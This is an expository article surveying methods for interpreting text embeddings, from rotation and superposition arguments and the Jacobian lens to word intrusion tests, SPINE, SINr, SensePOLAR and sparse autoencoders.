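Lengths and cosine similarities stay the same for the same reason. A linear classifier computes w·u + b, where w is its weights and b is a constant. Its predictions also stay the same if its weights are rotated in the same way, because (Rw)·(Ru) + b = w·u + b.

The toy vectors for "cold" illustrate how this affects a reader. The rotation turns the first two numbers, x and y, by 45 degrees, so they become (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. The classifier decides whether "cold" refers to staff (a positive score) or food (a negative score).

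| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold" in the original review | 0.60, 1.40, 0.87 | 1.41, 0.57, 0.87 |
| "Cold" in the swapped review | 1.40, 0.60, 0.87 | 1.41, −0.57, 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Classifier's weights | −1, 1, 0 | 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Classifier's scores | 0.8 and −0.8 | 0.8 and −0.8 |

Before the rotation, the first number stood for food and the second for staff. Afterwards, the first is proportional to their sum and the second to their difference. A reader could still work that out, but rotating a vector of 768 numbers can turn each of them into a mixture of all 768 without changing search results or classifications. So even if a readable set of axes exists, countless unreadable sets perform equally well, and training on a task that depends only on similarities or a linear classifier does not favor the readable one.

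Some parts of training do favour particular axes. Inside each layer, a nonlinear function acts on hidden numbers one at a time, so rotating its input changes the outcome. The equations for EmbeddingGemma 2 contain two further cases. First, the developers want the vector to work when users keep only its first 128, 256 or 512 numbers, so they also apply their training objectives to these shortened vectors. The contrastive loss, which trains the model to place matching texts close together and others further apart, depends only on cosine similarities, so rotating the full vectors doesn't change it. But a rotation could move useful information from the front of the vector to the back and make the short versions worse. Second, the model is trained to match a larger model's vectors number by number, which ties its axes to those of the larger model.

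Neither case assigns a meaning to individual numbers in the embedding. Rotating the first 128 numbers among themselves leaves the contrastive loss unchanged at every length, and the larger model's axes aren't necessarily readable.

### More properties than dimensions

Finding the right matrix would be enough to undo a rotation, but superposition would be harder to undo. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more properties than its vector has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the resulting vector as a sum of a few active directions from a much larger set.

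Two dimensions are enough to store three properties in this way:

- unfriendly staff: (1, 0)
- cold food: (−0.5, 0.87)
- high prices: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can check for a property by taking the dot product of the review's vector with the property's direction. A review that mentions only unfriendly staff has the vector (1, 0) and scores 1 for staff and −0.5 for each of the others. A review that mentions unfriendly staff and cold food has the vector (0.5, 0.87) and scores about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the two correct properties still score highest. But if all three apply, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme works only when few properties apply at once. Vectors with more dimensions have room for many more directions that are almost perpendicular, which interfere less with each other.

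This vector has two axes for three properties, so no rotation can give each property its own axis and make the vector readable number by number. For example, the first number is −0.5 for cold food and also for high prices. Sparse autoencoders address this by rewriting the vector with more entries.

### The uneven spread of early vectors

Early contextual vectors were also hard to compare. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between random words would be 0. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors also occupied a narrow cone, which was narrower in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

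This crowding makes raw similarity scores misleading. If pairs of random words average 0.99, two uses of "cold" that score 0.95 are less alike than words picked at random, even though 0.95 looks nearly identical. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each score. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023), which rewrites BERT vectors as positions on scales between opposite word senses, corrects for the crowding by subtracting the average vector.

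More recent developers train models to counter this problem. EmbeddingGemma 2 is trained with a penalty equal to the average squared dot product between the vectors of different texts in a batch, which pushes the vectors towards right angles. For vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions, that average would be 1/768. The developers expect the penalty to make similarity scores easier to interpret. It doesn't make single dimensions easier to interpret, however, because rotating all the vectors together changes neither the penalty nor the contrastive loss.

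### One dimension, several apparent meanings

Researchers often interpret a dimension by collecting the texts on which its value is highest and looking for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether this method gives the same answer on different collections of text.

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without further training. The sentences came from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, general Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer computes for a marker at the start. They then selected the ten sentences from each collection with the highest value on a given dimension.

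Dimension 221 seemed to have a clear meaning on Quora, where the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and reported historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections could reasonably have named the dimension after the pattern there, but the name would not have fit the other two. Across the four collections, the dimensions examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

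The annotators did not know whether a set of ten sentences had the highest values on a dimension or was drawn at random. They also judged the sentences with the highest values along random directions, each of which mixes all 768 dimensions.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top of one of BERT's own dimensions | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top of a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
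| Random draw | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The samples are small, but they are consistent with the rotation argument, since BERT's own axes produced no more patterns than arbitrary ones. They also show that an apparent pattern is weak evidence that an axis is meaningful.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of the vector space, so the top sentences from different collections have little in common. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at its edge often share a topic even if the dimension does not correspond to that topic elsewhere. People also tend to see patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56 percent of directions, while another found 1.6 patterns per direction.

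Some meanings did carry over between collections. The team split each collection into five groups by a dimension's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of word-dimension pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed one in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once, but most trends found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

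### Reading directions instead of dimensions

A vector can contain much information that people have words for, even if none of its individual numbers means anything alone. A probe can find this information because it learns a weight for every dimension. To find unfriendly staff, for example, a linear probe would learn weights w and a constant b from labelled reviews, and answer yes whenever w·u + b is above zero. If the vectors are rotated, rotating the weights in the same way gives the same answers. Ethayarajh cites earlier experiments in which linear probes predicted properties such as a word's part of speech almost as well as the best systems of the time.

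However, probing requires someone to think of each property in advance and supply labelled examples. A probe for unfriendly staff will not reveal that the vector also encodes sarcasm. A probe can also succeed on information that is not useful for the model's task, as the experiments with verb tense showed.

Gurnee and colleagues went further with Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of words from a vector without anyone choosing the properties first. The researchers calculated how a small change to the vector at one layer would affect the model's final vectors at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. For a vector h, the lens computes

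softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into word scores, and softmax converts scores into positive weights, as it does in attention. The top words on the list are the ones the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70 percent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku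 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept, "ant", took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "6", directly. This suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer, and that the concept swap doesn't work just because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

Swapping one concept for another worked better for some kinds of concept than for others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of swapping "France" for "China", after which the model named China's capital, language, continent and currency. The full set of 192 swaps also covered months, animals and number words, and only 76 of them made the expected answer the model's first choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

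The readable part of the vector is small. About 25 word directions were active at a time, and together they accounted for no more than 10 percent of the variation in the vectors. But this part had a large effect on answers to multi-step questions. In a test with 90 questions, each unspoken concept was located with a separate method, and its direction was split into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials, although it held only 10 to 15 percent of the variation. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent.

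Even the readable part takes interpretation. The lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its later lists. It also splits concepts that have no single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Nor does it show how the words relate to each other. A list with "waiter", "soup", "cold" and "hot" would not show whether the waiter or the soup was cold, and the word counts had the same limitation.

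### Present, readable and used

In two of their experiments, Gurnee and colleagues test separately whether a model contains a piece of information, whether the lens shows it, and whether the model uses what the lens shows.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage followed by different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

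The other experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, the model has to track line length, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the lens. The model answered "46", and swapping the directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to "65".

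| Task | Is the information present? | Does the lens show it? | Does a swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage in Spanish | Yes | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Break lines at the right width | Yes | No | No |

The experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but the results were consistent across nearly all of them. The second row shows that correcting a model through its readable parts can fail. A person might see "Spanish" and change it without changing the model's behaviour, because the model also stores the language in a form that the lens does not show. The fourth row shows that an empty readout does not prove that the information is missing.

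Swaps provide stronger evidence of use than probes do, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a selected part of a vector can create its own interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) answers that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their method.

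The Jacobian lens also depends on a model that outputs words. EmbeddingGemma 2 outputs a single vector, so there are no word scores for the lens to use. To find out why a search engine or classifier built on such vectors treated two reviews as similar, a person can train probes for the properties they suspect are responsible, or rewrite the vectors in dimensions that people can name.

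## Readable word dimensions and the word intrusion test

The first vectors that researchers tried to rewrite in readable dimensions were static embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. In 2012 Murphy and colleagues built word vectors that were sparse (mostly zeros) and had no negative entries, and many later methods kept one or both properties. Contextual models have since replaced static vectors in most applications, but newer methods still use ideas from this work, which also established the standard test of whether people can make sense of a dimension.

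### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Chang and colleagues devised the word intrusion test in 2009 for topic models, which describe a collection of texts by themes and rank the words in each theme. If a theme's top words fit together, a person should be able to spot a word inserted among them. A dimension of a word embedding also ranks the vocabulary by value, so the same test works there.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, built each item in four steps:

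1. Choose a dimension and rank all words by their value on it.
2. Take the four highest-ranked words.
3. Add an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking that is also in the top 10 percent of some other dimension.
4. Shuffle the five words and ask a person which one doesn't belong.

The second condition in step 3 keeps out rare or very specialised words, which might stand out for that reason alone. A random guess is right 20 percent of the time.

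Their example is "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. It is a top word of another dimension, next to "relationships" and "connections". Here are two more items, assembled from top words that the paper lists:

- wound, poems, tissue, fracture, breathing
- critics, sergeant, positive, she, comments

In the first item, four words come from a dimension of a sparse vector, and the intruder is "poems". In the second, four words come from a dimension of a dense vector, and the intruder is "positive". A reader has little reason to pick "positive" over "she", the only pronoun, or "sergeant", the only military rank.

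The score is the share of items answered correctly, which includes lucky guesses. If people see the pattern in a share p of the dimensions and guess blindly on the rest, then

accuracy = p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

A score of 57 percent therefore corresponds to a visible pattern in about 46 percent of the dimensions, and a score of 71 percent to about 64 percent.

### Why zeros help

Sparse coding starts from finished dense vectors. Let x_i be the dense vector of word i, with 300 numbers. The method looks for a longer vector a_i, with 3,000 numbers in the case of GloVe, and a matrix D that holds one direction for each of the 3,000 entries. Adding up the directions in the proportions given by a_i should come close to x_i. The extra entries make room for properties that share dimensions in the dense vector, the problem described earlier as superposition. Faruqui and colleagues choose D and all the a_i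 to minimise

Σ_i ( ‖x_i − D a_i‖² + λ‖a_i‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in a_i, and a larger λ penalizes them more heavily. The third keeps the directions short, because longer directions would allow smaller entries and so weaken the penalty in the second term.

The second term sets some entries to exactly zero. For an entry a whose direction has length 1, the best value minimises (c − a)² + λ|a|, where c is the amount of that direction still missing from the reconstruction. If c is larger than λ/2, the best value is a = c − λ/2, and if c lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, it is a = 0. With λ = 1, for example, c = 2 gives a = 1.5, and c = 0.4 gives a = 0.

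This term also means that the axes can no longer be rotated freely. The vector (1, 0) and its rotation by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), have the same length, but the absolute values of their entries add up to 1 and 1.41, respectively. Sparse coding therefore tends to produce axes on which each word has few nonzero entries, though this does not guarantee that people can read those axes.

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) give a psychological reason to expect that word dimensions can be readable. When psychologists ask people to list a thing's properties, people name a few characteristic ones and seldom mention what it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty. A vector with few active entries and no negative ones resembles such a list. The lack of negative entries also leaves a reader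 only one end of each dimension to interpret.

Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges 100 items from dense vectors and 100 from sparse ones, drawn from the 25 highest-variance dimensions in each of four sets of vectors. On average, the judges found the intruder in 57 percent of the dense items and 71 percent of the sparse ones. These figures are described as agreement between judges in the paper's text but as accuracy in its table. Agreement rose less, from 70 to 77 percent. The sparse vectors in this test could have negative entries, so non-negativity does not explain the improvement.

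Making the dimensions readable caused little loss in performance. Across seven tasks, mostly text classification, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. The clearest loss was in word similarity, where researchers compare the cosine similarity of two word vectors with human ratings. For word2vec vectors, the correlation with those ratings fell from 43.6 to 41.7 on a 100-point scale. The sparse vectors were also longer, which may explain some of the gains because the classifiers had more inputs to weight.

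### SPINE

SPINE is a small neural network with 300 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 300 outputs, trained to reproduce its input. The values of the hidden units, each limited to the range from 0 to 1, form the new vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus two penalties. The first applies when a unit's average value over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. This alone does not guarantee zeros, since a unit could have the value 0.15 for every word. The second adds z(1 − z) for every hidden value z. This term is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1.

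The difference is easy to see in each dimension's top words. One of the strongest GloVe dimensions for "mathematics" has the top words "robes", "tito" and "aviation", while SPINE has one with "mathematical", "equations" and "theory". For "remote", SPINE has one dimension about villages and another about buttons and clicking, but both dimensions are active whenever the word appears, whatever the sentence is about.

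Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 of the 1,000 dimensions, showed each item to three crowd workers and took the majority answer. Workers found the intruder in 68 percent of the items when SPINE started from GloVe and 75 percent when it started from word2vec. With the original vectors, they found it in 23 and 26 percent, barely above chance. The sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues reached only 28 and 42 percent. The comparison favours SPINE because its developers chose its settings using an automatic measure of coherence, whereas Faruqui and colleagues chose theirs by performance on word similarity.

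SPINE beat GloVe on all six classification tasks and word2vec on three of the six. Word similarity scores fell in both cases, from 66.8 to 64.8 for GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the dimensions became more coherent but the vectors did much worse on the tasks. In the extreme case, every word would have its own dimension, so each dimension would be perfectly readable but the vectors for "cold" and "chilly" would have nothing in common.

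### Dimensions that come with names

With sparse coding and SPINE, a person has to work out what each dimension means. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this step by filling D with the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words instead of learning the directions. Each target word is then a weighted sum of a few of these words, plus a handful of grammatical directions such as "plural noun". For example, "carbon" is 0.79 × "nitrogen" + 0.30 × "fossil" + 0.13 × "wood" + …

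With about 20 active entries per word, a classifier of film reviews was right 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.4 percent for the original vectors. But accuracy on analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", fell from 88 to 20 percent, and was 50 percent with 127 active entries. The small errors in each reconstruction affect a classifier that adds up many words less than a task with one exact answer.

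A dimension's name can also be misleading. In the film-review classifier, the dimension "shall" counted in favour of a positive review. Its top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so Templeton concluded that it represented a formal, archaic tone rather than "shall" itself.

Another way to name a dimension is to stretch it between two opposites. Psychologists have long asked people to rate things on such scales, for example from "right" to "wrong". An earlier system, POLAR, placed static word vectors on scales of this kind, but a static vector for "right" mixes the opposite of "wrong" with the opposite of "left". SensePOLAR, the method Engler and colleagues built for BERT, has a separate scale for each sense:

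1. WordNet, a dictionary database, supplies 1,763 pairs of opposite senses with example sentences.
2. BERT computes a vector for the word in each of its example sentences, and the average of these vectors represents the sense.
3. Subtracting one sense vector from its opposite gives the axis a_i.
4. For a word with vector x in a new sentence, the method finds scores p_1, p_2 and so on such that p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2 + … + p_1763 a_1763 = x.

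Since x has only 768 numbers, many sets of scores solve the last equation. SensePOLAR takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. A drawback for readers is that a word's score on one scale then depends on which other scales are in the list. This choice also spreads the scores over many scales instead of setting most to zero, so a person looks only at the largest scores.

Engler and colleagues replaced the BERT vectors with these scores and retrained the layers that make the prediction. A standard measure of question answering barely changed, from 93.15 to 93.12. Results fell more on sentence similarity (89.0 to 84.2) and on a small dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another (63.2 to 59.9).

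SensePOLAR's scales have given names, so the study tested whether people agreed with its placement of words on them. For each of 15 words in a short context, three people saw SensePOLAR's top five scales mixed with five random ones from the lower half, and picked the five that described the word best. They chose SensePOLAR's top scale 88 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and both of its top two 56 percent of the time, against 22 percent. Some placements were strange. For example, "doctor" leaned heavily towards "guilty" on the scale from "innocent" to "guilty", probably because more is written about guilty doctors than about innocent ones. A word's score reflects the texts in which the word appears, so it does not always mean what a reader would expect from the scale's name.

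### Independent components and word communities

Independent component analysis was developed to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded in one room. It first rescales the data so that every direction varies equally, then rotates the axes so that the values along them deviate as much as possible from a bell curve. Sums of many independent influences tend towards a bell curve, so an axis whose values are far from one is more likely to reflect a single influence.

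*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) applied this to word2vec vectors with 512 dimensions. Because the transformation is linear, Musil and Mareček expected performance to stay the same and did not measure it. People can also combine the components. In vectors trained on fiction, the words with the highest product of the "sound" and "animals" components included "growl", "barking" and "purr". Some components are readable but not very useful, such as one in vectors trained on news that groups the surnames of famous people called David.

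Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, do without dense vectors. Their method, SINr, links words that occur near each other in a collection of texts, and an algorithm divides this network into communities, groups of words with many links among themselves. Each community becomes a dimension. The value of a word on it is

(weight of the word's links into the community) ÷ (weight of all its links)

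In an invented example, "cold" has links with a total weight of 10, of which 6 go to words about weather, 3 to words about food and 1 to words about illness. Its values are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these three groups and zero everywhere else. A reader can trace each value back to words that occurred together, which is impossible with SPINE.

On the British National Corpus, this produced 8,454 dimensions. On one set of word pairs, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.66 for both SINr and SPINE, compared with 0.72 for word2vec. When a computer grouped nouns into categories such as birds and vehicles, word2vec also scored highest, at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for SPINE and 0.76 for SINr. Training took 571 seconds of processor time for SINr and about 130,000 for SPINE.

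SINr was also more stable than SPINE and word2vec. Prouteau and colleagues trained each method ten times on the same texts and compared each word's nearest neighbours between runs. With SPINE, usually more than 80 percent of the neighbours changed, and with word2vec 38 to 50 percent did. SINr's neighbours changed much less. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, report only 7 percent overlap between the top five dimensions from two runs of SPINE, although they do not explain how they matched dimensions across runs. Anyone who names SPINE's dimensions by hand may have to name them again after retraining.

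### The same method at 28 and 77 percent

Intrusion scores vary so much between studies that only comparisons within one study mean much.

| Study | Dense vectors | Readable vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | 57% | Sparse coding 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, from GloVe | 23% | Sparse coding 28%, SPINE 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, from word2vec | 26% | Sparse coding 42%, SPINE 75% |
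| Templeton | 31% | Sparse coding 77%, named words 80% |
| Musil and Mareček | 31% | Independent components 42% |
| Prouteau and colleagues | not tested | SPINE 36%, SINr 35% |

Sparse coding scored 28 percent in one word intrusion test and 77 percent in Templeton's. Templeton used different starting vectors and 3,000 dimensions instead of 1,000, removed capitalised words from the items, and picked intruders from the bottom half of a dimension without requiring them to rank high in another. Any of these differences could have made the items easier. Workers who saw the name of the dimension as a hint reached 84 percent.

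Musil and Mareček tested both ends of every component, although usually only one end has a pattern. Even if every component were readable at one end, people would find the intruder in only about 60 percent of the items, including lucky guesses. They found it in 42 percent, which is better than it seems when compared with that maximum.

The training data and test design, as well as worse dimensions, could explain SPINE's fall to 36 percent. Prouteau and colleagues trained SPINE and SINr on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, compared with 15,000 in the original SPINE experiment. They sampled 200 dimensions from each method and showed 19 master's students three top words from a dimension and an intruder, so a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. The students could also mark two words as possible intruders or say that all four belonged together. When they chose a single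 word, they were right 72 percent of the time for SPINE and 74 percent for SINr.

The paper reports broader success rates of 57 percent for SPINE and 62 percent for SINr, which also count cases where students hesitated between the intruder and another word, and a few where they found all four words consistent. Counting the cases where students found all four words consistent as successes is hard to justify, because a student who thinks the intruder fits has missed it.

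### Scoring without people

Paying people to judge every dimension is expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, compiled 110 categories, such as "metals" and "cooking", with more than 6,500 words in total. For dimension i and a category j with n_j words, their score is

score(i, j) = 100 × (category words among the top 5 × n_j words of the dimension) ÷ n_j

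If a category has 20 words and 8 of them are among the dimension's top 100, the score is 40. The dimension's final score is the highest it gets for any category at either the top or the bottom of the ranking. The average over all dimensions was 12.0 for GloVe and 5.1 for random vectors. Vectors that Şenel and colleagues built from the same 110 categories scored 71.3, which is a check on the formula but not independent evidence that people can read the vectors.

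Unlike a single intrusion item, this score measures degrees of readability. But it can only detect patterns in the list, so a dimension of famous people named David would score poorly even though a person might see the pattern at once. Şenel and colleagues did not compare the score with people's answers to intrusion items, so their claim that it can replace the test remains unproven.

DistRatio, which Fei Sun and colleagues proposed in 2016, keeps the intruder but replaces the person with a distance:

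DistRatio = average distance from the top words to the intruder ÷ average distance between the top words

A DistRatio of 1 means that the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from each other. In Xia and Zhu's experiments, GloVe scored 0.99, sparse coding 1.12 and SPINE 1.25, which is the same order as in SPINE's test with crowd workers. But DistRatio uses distances from the embedding itself, so if the embedding places unrelated words close together, the ratio can be high for a list that makes no sense to anyone. Şenel and colleagues raised this objection to similar measures.

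Musil and Mareček gave the items to a language model, GPT-3.5, which turned out to favour words in certain positions. They therefore ran each item five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and counted it as solved if the model was right at least three times. Independent random guesses would pass this rule on only about 6 percent of items, compared with 20 percent for a person who answers once. The levels are therefore not comparable, but the order can be:

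| Judge | word2vec | Independent components |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 51% |

The independent components scored as more coherent with all three judges. The gap was larger with the stronger model, so its size depends on the judge as well as on the vectors. The models were also given four words drawn at random from the top 20 rather than the top four. The paper compares only totals, so it does not establish that a model and a person succeed on the same dimensions. Researchers now use language models in a related way to score the features of sparse autoencoders.

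### What four top words leave out

An intrusion item covers a tiny part of a dimension. About 85 percent of SPINE's values are zero, so with 15,000 words an average dimension is active for about 2,250 of them, and people see only four. Even if those four are about cooking, the other 2,246 may not be. One of the strongest SINr dimensions for "mint" has guitar brands as its top words, because the corpus contains advertisements for used guitars in mint condition. The guitar words would easily pass an intrusion test, but a reader who saw that dimension listed for "mint" would probably be confused.

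People can also find the intruder without knowing what the dimension means. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the first four words can all be adjectives and "identity" is a noun. Someone who notices only this would choose the right word but could not predict whether "military" or "chemical" would have a high value on the dimension. Asking people to name the dimension and then predict its value for new words would be a stricter test of readability.

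The word intrusion test also does not involve a model that uses the dimensions. Templeton's film-review classifier is linear, and its largest weights are for the dimensions named "dreadful", "horrible" and "fabulous". A reader can therefore see what the prediction depends on, except where a dimension's name is misleading, as with "shall". If a deep network processed the same vectors, the intrusion score would not show which dimensions affected the prediction. Templeton notes that there is no way to measure interpretability in such classifiers, where it would be most useful.

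The word intrusion test needs a fixed ranking of words, which static vectors provide. Contextual embeddings have no such ranking, so each item would have to show words in their sentences. People might then reject a sentence for its topic or style rather than for the meaning of the word. Engler and colleagues avoided this problem by asking which scales suited a word in a given context. Sparse autoencoders trained on the internal vectors of language models similarly extend sparse coding from words to contexts.

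## Sparse autoencoders as readable text embeddings

SPINE was a small sparse autoencoder for static word vectors. Researchers now train much larger ones on the internal vectors of language models. Because those vectors depend on context, one feature can respond to "cold" when it describes a person's manner and another when it describes temperature.

### From a dense vector to a list of features

Let x be a dense vector with d numbers. An encoder turns it into a code z with n entries, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the original, x̂:

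z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in the proportions given by z. Training minimises the average, over many vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

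As in sparse coding, the two terms trade accuracy against the number of active entries. Sparse coding searches for the best code for each new vector, while an autoencoder computes the code in a single step, which is faster but can be less exact.

The code is again longer than the input, so that overlapping properties can have their own entries. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) used codes two to nine times as long as the input. Without the penalty, a longer code would help little, because the network could copy x without separating the properties.

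The three overlapping directions from the earlier superposition example illustrate this: unfriendly staff (1, 0), cold food (−0.5, 0.87) and high prices (−0.5, −0.87). A review with the first two complaints has the vector (0.5, 0.87). Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights and adds a constant of 0.25 to each score.

1. The encoder's scores are 0.75 for staff, 0.75 for food and −0.75 for prices.
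2. ReLU changes the last score to zero, so the code is (0.75, 0.75, 0).
3. The decoder computes 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.375, 0.65).

The right two features are active, but the reconstruction is a quarter too short. The squared error is about 0.06, and the penalty adds 1.5λ. Without the constant, the autoencoder would reproduce a review with one complaint exactly but return this vector at only half its length. The constant reduces that shortfall to a quarter but makes the reconstruction of a review with one complaint a quarter too long.

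The penalty also shrinks the active entries, just as it turned 2 into 1.5 in sparse coding. Many researchers therefore replace it with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this shrinkage as its reason for choosing TopK.

### Labels, and one vector per document

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) name a feature by giving a language model ten random texts that activate it, with the activating words marked, and ten that do not. They ask the model for the most specific property that the first ten share and the other ten lack.

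The inactive examples are meant to rule out labels that are too broad. If a feature responds to rude waiters, the label "restaurant review" fits all ten active texts. A review with polite waiters among the inactive texts would show that the label is too broad, but a random draw from a large collection may not contain one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore counts a label as well supported only if it also passes tests on such near misses.

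O'Neill and colleagues had a language model label each feature from the five texts that activated it most strongly, which leaves out weaker activations. They then gave the label to a second language model and had it rate its confidence that the feature would be active in each of six new texts. The median correlation between these ratings and whether the feature was active was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science abstracts and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy abstracts, although such scores also contain errors.

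A language model has a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so the autoencoder produces one code per token. To get one vector per document, Jiang and colleagues take each feature's highest value on any token:

v_i = max over all tokens t of z_i(t)

Here are some invented values for the restaurant review:

| Feature | waiter | cold | soup | hot | Whole review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
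| Unfriendly staff | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Hot food | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cold food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging a feature's activations across a long review would almost erase a single complaint. Taking the maximum preserves the complaint but discards how often and where the feature was active. A longer text also has more chances to activate any given feature.

Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the "reader", the model that processes the texts, and an existing autoencoder trained on the reader's vectors at layer 50. The autoencoder's code has 65,536 entries, 61,521 of which had labels. The texts can come from people or from any other model, because the aim is to describe the texts rather than the reader.

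This changes what faithfulness requires, because a count or cluster computed from the code depends on the labelled entries. Each label may still be wrong, and nobody can follow how the reader computes an entry's value.

### Finding differences and correlations

To compare two collections of text, Jiang and colleagues calculate how often each feature is active in each collection and look at the largest differences. They tested this on film descriptions sorted by genre and on chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference and gave 1 point for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 described the difference directly from the two collections, without the autoencoder, it scored clearly higher on films (0.90) and about the same on tones (0.78).

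The scoring can also be too harsh. For the "organized" tone, one of the top features was about transitions between questions and answers, and GPT-5 gave it half a point. But the instruction for that tone had asked for answers written as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature described the difference more precisely than the name "organized" did.

For chatbot answers whose differences were not known in advance, one language model wrote at most ten hypotheses based on the top features, and another checked each hypothesis against every answer. Grok-4, for example, offered further help 46 percentage points more often than the next model, GPT-5. On average, the hypotheses from the autoencoder described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models.

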